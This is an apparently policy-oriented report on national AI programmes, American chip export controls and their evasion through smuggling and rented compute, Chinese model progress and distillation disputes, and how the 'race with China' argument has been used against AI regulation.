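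In Mongolia, a private company called Egune AI built its own chatbot because foreign ones handled Mongolian badly. Its founder, Badral Sanlig, told Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke for a 2025 column published in the Taipei Times that the first model wrote good poetry but its general knowledge was "almost zero". Its successor has 70 billion parameters. Sanlig said it understands Mongolian text and culture as well as a local does, though this is his opinion and not a test result. Egune had about 20,000 daily users, well under 1% of Mongolians, and was not yet profitable. One of its customers is the country's second-biggest commercial bank.

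Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, cost about $550,000. Much of that came from CAF, the region's development bank. The model is adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and is intended for developers to build on, not to rival ChatGPT. The team had a harder job than Egune in one respect, because foreign models already write excellent Spanish and Portuguese. Any advantage has to come from knowing more about the region, which few benchmarks measure.

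The Ugandan nonprofit Sunbird AI has better evidence. In 2025 it adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 into Sunflower, a model for Uganda's many languages, with versions of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. In Sunbird's tests, Sunflower scored higher on comprehension than any other model in most of these languages. These are again a developer's own results, but they are plausible because large companies start with the African languages with the most speakers, such as Swahili, and may not get to the smaller ones for years.

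### Are these prestige projects?

Thorbecke thinks a country that trains its own foundation model risks "an expensive exercise in futility" that would mainly benefit chipmakers. She quotes James Landay of Stanford, who says the term "sovereign AI" came from Nvidia, possibly as a way to sell more chips. She thinks governments would do better to run existing models locally and build tools for hospitals, banks and public services.

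Some evidence from India supports this. Nvidia says its engineers helped Sarvam build its models and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia's software. ZenteiQ used Google's chips. Compute takes the largest share of the mission's money. Indian data-centre companies keep part of that share, but they have to buy the hardware abroad.

Thorbecke's estimate that a foundation model takes billions of dollars applies to models competing at the frontier. Sarvam's training run probably cost a few million at most, and Latam-GPT's whole budget is tiny compared with a national economy. Gordon reports that the founder of Hong Kong's Votee AI argues governments don't need the most powerful models. The criticism that countries build models for prestige is therefore much stronger against a trillion-parameter Indian model than against Sunflower.

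Defenders of these programmes say the work builds skills. Sarvam's previous model, an adaptation of Mistral Small, scored 8 on the Intelligence Index, and the first large model it trained from scratch scored 18. Nvidia's help makes it harder to tell how much of that improvement was Sarvam's own, but the engineers keep what they learned. They can also use those skills to run and adapt foreign models, as Token Factory does. Raghavan wants India to invest in talent as well as models and compute, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026).

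The argument from bargaining power is weaker. A tolerable domestic model lets a country refuse bad terms from OpenAI or Google, but so does downloading Kimi or DeepSeek, which are far better than anything India has built. A domestic model adds bargaining power mainly where a government won't trust Chinese weights, as in defence, or if Chinese companies stop publishing them.

Local data is the best justification for these projects. A team with a good collection of Urdu court records or Luganda conversations can use it again when a better base model comes out. Collecting such data is also the part of the work that foreign companies are least likely to do. A government could pay to collect and reuse this data without training a model from scratch. Sahdev recommends something close to this for India.

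## How much do these programmes depend on foreign chips, models and data?

Almost every programme outside China trains on American chips, and most model projects start from weights that an American or Chinese company published. Chinese companies train their own models, but the largest still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and American companies accuse several of copying answers from American models. This dependence matters to the race argument, which assumes that a rival would build the same systems whatever the leader did. The leader can hold back a rival that needs its chips, and a rival that learns from the leader's models will probably slow down when the leader does.

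Losing a foreign supplier mostly affects what a country can build next. Chips already in a data centre keep running and downloaded weights keep working, so a country that lost every foreign supplier would still have its current chatbot.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train language models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. Joshi cites a CNAS finding that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of tracked infrastructure projects, and adds that all 38,000 chips in India's national pool came from American firms. Switching from Nvidia to AMD, Google or Cerebras does not reduce Washington's power over the supply, because these companies are American too.

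The US government controls exports of advanced chips through licences. These can apply even to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, because American technology was used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the current system to a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviews each application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses, while "case-by-case review" gives the seller a real chance of approval.

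The bureau tightened the rules in 2023. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Then it loosened them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The cut-off depends partly on total processing performance (TPP):

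$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is below the limit of 21,000, but Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it, at about 36,000. Sellers must also show that exports won't delay American orders, and for each product they can send China no more than half as many units as they ship to American customers.

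Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200s was in mainland China and Hong Kong. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. Hong Kong suits both governments because it counts as China under American export law, so the January policy covers it, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border.

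### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. But the requirement covered shipments of chips, and it was less clear how far it applied to customers who only rented them.

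An interim rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. About 760 H200s provide that much computing power. Judging by SK Telecom's training run for A.X K1, a data centre just under the threshold could still train a model of that size for a Chinese customer in three to five months. At the same efficiency, a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about a year and a half.

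Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when selling to qualifying American buyers. Chinese chip designers will find it harder to use TSMC. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule is very unlikely to have affected any model released so far.

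It is hard to guess how long the rule will last. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". The same administration had loosened the chip controls ten months earlier.

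### How many restricted chips reach China anyway

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 H200s between them by August.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. The ratio alone is weak evidence, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped, so an ordinary server that travels through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. The prices are better evidence, because servers that went through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, roughly the cost of a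 machine full of Nvidia's AI chips. Nanos and his co-authors put the trade visible in public figures at $11 billion or more in 2026. But they work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on private sources that outsiders can't check.

They also report the first effects of the November rule. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related data centres on hold. A Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

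### What China's own chips can do

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, can perform up to about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 80% of the rate of Nvidia's H200 and a third of that of its B200. Huawei makes up the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and has more total computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, but uses about four times the electricity.

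This approach needs many chips, which China has trouble making. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap in computing power and data transfer. But it identifies manufacturing as the first bottleneck, because American controls on chipmaking equipment make production at frontier scale more expensive. Using three Huawei chips in place of one from Nvidia makes the shortage of chips worse.

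Epoch AI also found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia chips. This seems to contradict the headline of James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August. Both could be right if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers win most new sales in mainland China while the big developers keep training on Nvidia chips that they bought earlier or rent abroad. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing let companies buy H200s in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", which suggests that domestic chips are not yet good or plentiful enough for training.

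Critics think the controls speed up the replacement of Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they may give Huawei, Cambricon and others a market, which subsidies never could. The argument has some merit, because chipmakers need large customers to pay for the next design and find faults in the current one. But Beijing is also reserving that market for Chinese chipmakers. Washington offered ByteDance and Tencent up to 200,000 H200s between them, and about a tenth of that number had arrived by August. If Washington dropped its controls, Huawei would probably keep much of its protected market, and Chinese developers would have better chips in the meantime.

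### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Export controls on chips have probably held back Chinese labs, though nobody has a good measure of how much. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of capital. The two effects are hard to separate. Z.ai's yearly spending on research and development compute was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would not have closed that gap.

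RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China, but that they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. This is consistent with the available compute figures. At A.X K1's efficiency, ByteDance's 10,000 H200s could pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about six weeks. But a developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve users, and OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is enough to rent two to four million H200-class chips all year. A Chinese company can therefore release an excellent model and still try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers than its US rivals.

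The main evidence that the chip controls failed is the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that it had seemingly fallen to weeks by July 2026. But the three years was a guess, and "weeks" fits only the indexes most favourable to Chinese models. CAISI found in April that the gap had stayed about the same. The controls have also never been properly tested, because so many chips have been smuggled or rented. A narrowing gap therefore can't show that the controls failed, although none of this proves that they worked.

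Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, attributes part of their progress to efficiency. But better methods spread, and an American company that adopts them can use them on far more chips.

Some people in the Chinese industry are less confident than the headlines suggest. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), warned that the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. His warning carries more weight than Anthropic's similar argument, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, that compute limits hold Chinese labs back. Tang has a company to promote, so the warning goes against his interests, whereas Anthropic would gain from a weaker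 competitor. Ahmed's November forecast of a lag of up to nine months will be easier to judge in 2027, once the remote-access rule has had time to make a difference.

### Open weights and published methods

Countries that adapt a model depend on whoever publishes the original, and the best open-weight models now come from China. A team that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to a substitute such as K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi. Its model would immediately be somewhat less capable, and would fall further behind with each Chinese release the team missed.

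China has proposed export controls of its own, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. The United States has abandoned its broader controls on certain model weights. The Biden administration issued them in January 2025, its successor never enforced them, and the November rule formally removed them. Models that customers use through a provider's website are easier to cut off, as happened in June 2026 when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

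Once a method is published, nobody can control who uses it, so Sber and Yandex were able to use designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Secrecy doesn't protect an idea for long either. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that reasoning at length greatly improves a model's answers to hard problems, but it didn't publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published how it was trained.

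DeepSeek did real research, but it knew the approach worked before it used its limited compute on it. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would no longer learn from them which approaches work. They would have to run more failed experiments, which is where a shortage of chips limits them most.

### What American companies say about copying

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and it works especially well when those answers include worked reasoning or the steps of a programming task. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

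In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that Anthropic has separately traced such campaigns to seven labs. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

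DeepSeek had denied a similar charge about OpenAI's models in 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Its researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. That denial doesn't cover what Anthropic alleged in February 2026.

EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much the copying helped. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Distillation on that scale can't account for a base model's general knowledge, but it could account for much of what a developer adds in post-training, where a small amount of data can have a large effect, as it did on the mathematical skill of the Emirati model K2-Think.

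ByteDance is the nearest thing to a control group for distillation. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. In August it was the one Chinese lab that Anthropic had not accused. Yet its Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview came close to the American leader on LMArena in March 2026. A Chinese company can apparently get close to the frontier without copying, at least on a ranking where pleasant answers score well. But ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot or DeepSeek, and a start-up may need distillation more.

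Distillation probably saves Chinese start-ups months of post-training work but doesn't explain most of what their models can do. American companies can reduce it by checking accounts more carefully. They can't stop it completely while they sell access to the public, because customers can use the answers they receive to train other models.

### Trained people

China has the people it needs. Anthropic, which has every reason to stress China's weaknesses, says Chinese labs have "world-class talent". The US government can refuse to license chip exports, but it has no comparable control over engineers working in China.

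Skilled people are scarcer elsewhere. Russia lost many programmers after 2022, and Nvidia's engineers helped India's Sarvam build its models. A government can download a model faster than it can assemble a team to build one, though training a model gives people experience that stays useful even if the model is mediocre.

### The Emirati supercomputer in India

A single sovereign AI project can depend on several countries. In February 2026, G42, a technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the university MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras. The UAE and Indian governments formalised the deal in May. The funding is Emirati, the chips are American, and Indian rules require the data to stay in India.

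If the 8 exaflops refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the machine has about as much computing power as 8,000 H200s. At A.X K1's training efficiency, it could repeat Sarvam 105B's pre-training in under four days and complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in seven or eight weeks. That would be a big improvement for Indian developers.

India gets control over the data and over who uses the machine, but not over the supply of spare parts or the next generation of chips. For those it also depends on G42, whose access to American technology depends on politics. The Biden administration put the UAE under export restrictions in 2023 over its ties to Chinese companies. The UAE then cut back those ties and, in Joshi's account, came to rely more on Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the UAE, but it could tighten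 them again.

Joshi views the arrangement more favourably, calling it "managed interdependence", and thinks countries can limit their exposure by spreading it across partners. The UAE has also gained some influence in Washington by investing in American firms. That is a sensible way to get computing power, but it gives neither India nor the UAE the means to build a frontier model against American wishes. G42 reportedly plans to offer other governments similar facilities.

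### Which programmes could carry on alone?

| Programme | Chips | Models | If foreign supplies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Domestic chips, but large developers train mainly on Nvidia | Own models, with some alleged copying | New models near today's frontier, arriving more slowly |
| South Korea and Japan | Nvidia | Mostly own models in South Korea, a mixture in Japan | New models until the chips become outdated |
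| United Arab Emirates | American, under licence | Mostly own models | New models until the chips become outdated |
| Russia | Nvidia, in unknown numbers | Own models with Chinese designs, and one flagship built on Qwen | Smaller new models on ageing chips |
| India | American | Own and adapted models | Smaller new models on existing chips |
| SEA-LION, Latam-GPT, Sunflower | Small amounts of foreign compute | Mostly adapted from Llama, Gemma or Qwen | Current models, with no better base to move to |

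South Korea has more bargaining power than its row in the table suggests, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs. Russia can fall back on Chinese models, which already process about a third of the tokens on Yandex's cloud. Neither country could use its advantage to replace frontier American models.

Only China could keep approaching the frontier without American help. It has the engineers and the methods, and it makes some of its own chips, though not enough. "Rivals will build their own" is therefore true of China in the long run. But the race argument usually depends on the stronger claim that China would build the same system at nearly the same time even if American companies held back. Chinese developers have so far used Nvidia chips and learned from American models. Without either, they would very likely trail by more than the current four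 to eight months.

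## What does the race argument against regulation claim, and who makes it?

People who argue against regulating AI nearly always have China in mind as the rival. At its strongest, their argument is that advanced AI will bring great economic and military power, and that China is able to build it. The US government can write rules for American developers but not for Chinese ones. If it slows its own companies, they argue, the dangerous systems will arrive anyway and will belong to a government that Americans have more reason to fear.

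The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, makes this case in Khosla Ventures' *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*. He thinks AI could do nearly two-thirds of all economically valuable work within twenty years. The winning country could then offer the world almost free AI doctors and teachers, and its values would spread with them. Khosla accepts that AI has real risks, but he considers a Chinese government with unconstrained power a much greater risk, and warns that "AI regulation could tilt the race in our adversary's direction". He also rejects treaties, because he thinks a country's use of AI is harder to verify than its nuclear weapons.

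### Six premises and two versions

Khosla mostly argues that regulation would make the West lose its lead, while other people argue that it would achieve nothing. Each argument depends on four of the six premises below.

| Premise | Futility version | Lost-lead version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals can build comparable systems without the regulated country's help | Needed | Needed |
| 2. They will do so whatever that country does | Needed | Not needed |
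| 3. They will not restrain their own developers | Needed | Needed |
| 4. Regulation slows domestic developers enough to change who leads | Not needed | Needed |
| 5. Losing the lead is worse than the harm regulation would prevent | Not needed | Needed |
| 6. A rule that binds only some developers prevents little | Needed | Not needed |

According to the futility version of the argument, the harm happens whether or not a country regulates. That is true only if rivals can build the dangerous system, would do so even if the regulating country held back, and would let their companies release it. It also requires that a rule covering only domestic companies would prevent little harm. A rule that protects people from products sold at home, for example, has some value whatever happens abroad. This version doesn't depend on what the rule costs, because even a free rule would be pointless if it prevented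 nothing.

The lost-lead version of the argument is that regulation might prevent real harm but isn't worth losing the lead to a rival. This is true only if a rival is able to take the lead and unwilling to slow its own developers, the rule causes a long enough delay, and losing the lead is worse than the harm the rule prevents. The rival needn't have planned to build the system anyway, since a government that speeds up only because it sees Washington hesitate could also take the lead.

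People often use both versions at once, although they fit together badly. The closer China is, the more plausible it is that American rules are futile. But if China is only a few months behind and will stay there, regulation puts only a few months' lead at risk, and that lead would have to be extremely valuable to justify forgoing regulation.

### Many countries build models, but few are rivals

Supporters of the first premise often point to how widely AI has spread. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the AI genie was out of the bottle and that anyone could send AI software across the world "at the press of a button". Leach (2026) quotes this in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* as an example of how the industry presents AI as inevitable.

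Dally was right about software that already exists. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and no American rule can change that. But a rule about the next frontier model is futile only if a rival can build that model, and downloading the previous one doesn't give a country the chips and engineers it needs. The models in CNAS's index that were trained from scratch are all far behind the frontier, and even South Korea is aiming only to match China's models.

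Other countries are building models, but that is poor evidence that a rival will match the most advanced ones. Only China provides good evidence of that, and its released models have trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months on broad tests. The race argument is therefore about China, even when its advocates talk about the whole world.

### The 2023 debate over a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Around the same time, a Microsoft executive who did not believe China would slow down gave Vox the standard reply to such proposals: "if the US slows down, do we believe China will slow down as well?"

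Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, which quotes the remark, points out that China was already regulating AI. It argues that if rushed AI threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, the United States would have lost the contest by racing. This challenges the fifth premise by counting harm from AI among the things that could make a country lose its position. The objection depends on how much damage AI does, which nobody knew in 2023.

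In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was far more worried about the technology itself. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years. He still opposed an American pause in development because he thought it would hand AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". That objection applies much less to a rule that requires safety tests while training continues.

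Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, also dismissed a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, comparing AI to a gold rush without rules. His reason is weaker than Amodei's because most of the companies involved were American, and Congress could have regulated them.

### From California to the White House

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

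The White House took up the argument in January 2025. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes, and urged European allies not to work with them.

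In March, companies sent the government their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and security. Google wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to deploying AI quickly but also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model.

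Senator Ted Cruz then announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at the hearing in May and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also wanted to beat China, so the disagreement was about which rules would get in the way.

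Later that month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The case for the ban relied heavily on the cost of complying with many different state laws. A single set of federal rules would avoid most of that cost, so this argument supports uniform regulation at least as well as no regulation.

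### One race, opposite policies

People who agree there is a race can want different things from the government. At an event that September, described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI. Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology around the world.

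Khosla also supports strong export controls and much more spending on safety research. But export controls are regulation, and they reduce sales at companies such as Nvidia. Anyone who supports them already accepts that a rule can hurt an American company and still be good for American security, so the remaining dispute is whether this is also true of safety rules.

### The American debate in 2026

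By 2026 the argument could delay even a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that in May Trump postponed an order that would have invited companies to share new models with the government before release. According to Lawfare, he told reporters that the order could "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China. The White House issued a version of the order on 2 June. Later that month the government took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for about 20 days, so the administration was evidently willing to hold back American models when it saw a reason to, despite its earlier worry about a voluntary review.

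Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports on a bipartisan House proposal from June that would override state laws for three years, instead of the ten proposed earlier, and write existing federal AI programmes into law.

Then some leading companies asked for a slowdown. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, and that the companies wanted the government to make the slowdown apply to everyone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already opposed the idea.

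Republican leaders responded by warning that the United States could fall behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the labs accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead. Trump warned that tighter safety rules could help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Vance sounded more amused by the companies, and perhaps more sympathetic to them, than he had in Paris. He said they were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

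Amodei's appeal seems to contradict his 2023 testimony, but he may have changed his mind about only one premise. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) interprets Amodei's letter as an attempt to protect the American lead. If that is right, Amodei still thinks losing the lead would be terrible, but now believes the United States can slow down somewhat without losing it.

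*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds that members of the Congress elected in the November midterms want strict regulation. The president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill they pass.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind much of this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He defines it as the view that reaching the frontier before rivals matters most, so until a state has a secure lead, it should minimize rules that might slow its developers.

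Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the race argument and rejects them all. The argument assumes that the extra speed from deregulation turns into a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough delay to matter in the race, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hurried, lightly supervised AI takes away. The assumption about delay is the fourth premise in the table, while the other two explain why losing the lead might be worse than the harm that rules would prevent.

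His term covers only the version of the argument about losing a lead. A minister in a small country with no hope of leading in AI could still think domestic rules were pointless, because the dangerous models would come from America or China.

The Regulation Sacrifice, as Abiri describes it, is also a more extreme position than most advocates take in public. It values every extra month of speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. Trump's worry about a voluntary review comes close to that, but Altman's request for "sensible regulation" and Anthropic's support for government testing do not. Refuting the extreme position would not refute the more modest claim that some safety rules reduce security more than they improve it.

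### How companies and officials spread the argument

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that new competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former senior security officials followed with a similarly worded letter. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of the industry, cites a Politico investigation that found all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

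Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming study by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives more recent examples. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran ads about the race on Facebook and television. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

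In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later decided that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

These examples show that companies thought the argument was worth paying for, but it is harder to show that it changed what politicians did. Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, sorting statements by theme, and concludes that industry witnesses supplied ideas that senators then adopted. Her quotations don't always support that order of events. She pairs Dally's remark about the genie with a nearly identical one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker may have picked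 up the phrase from the industry somewhere else, or both men may have used a cliché. The near-unanimous Senate vote against the ban on state laws shows that the argument can fail despite the money behind it.

In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the idea largely to governments and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. They also report critics' view that it exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely created and promoted the story of a race with China to superintelligence. The story's origin does not settle whether China is in fact in such a race.

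### What a speaker's interest proves

Most of these people would gain if Congress believed them, but that doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite interests in chip exports and disagree about whether selling advanced chips to China strengthens the American position. One of them must be right, even though both have an interest in the answer.

A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has an interest in it. Zuckerberg had reason to warn about Chinese companies in 2018 whether or not breaking up Facebook would have helped them, so his warning is weak evidence that it would have. Test results from several independent evaluators are better evidence of how close China is in AI, because they don't depend on a lobbyist's word.

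Amodei's call for a slowdown could delay his own company's products, which would normally give it more weight, but a slowdown that binds everyone would also protect the companies already leading, so his motives are hard to judge. The critics have interests too. China's state media would be expected to disapprove of anything that preserves an American lead. Transformer's main funder has also supported several of the organisations in its account, as the author discloses. The author also concedes that some advocates of the race argument are sincere.

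### The Chinese counterpart

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. In 2025 Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers, writing in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. Chinese officials tend to present their country as the one under attack. China's ambassador to the United Nations, for example, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development.

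Abiri thinks talk of a race has weakened Chinese regulation too. When Beijing issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. He acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't follow policy debates in Beijing as they can in Washington. The final rules still kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments, so concern about competition didn't override everything else.

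China called the September slowdown plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The experts Qi quotes see little difference between the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because they think both want to contain China.

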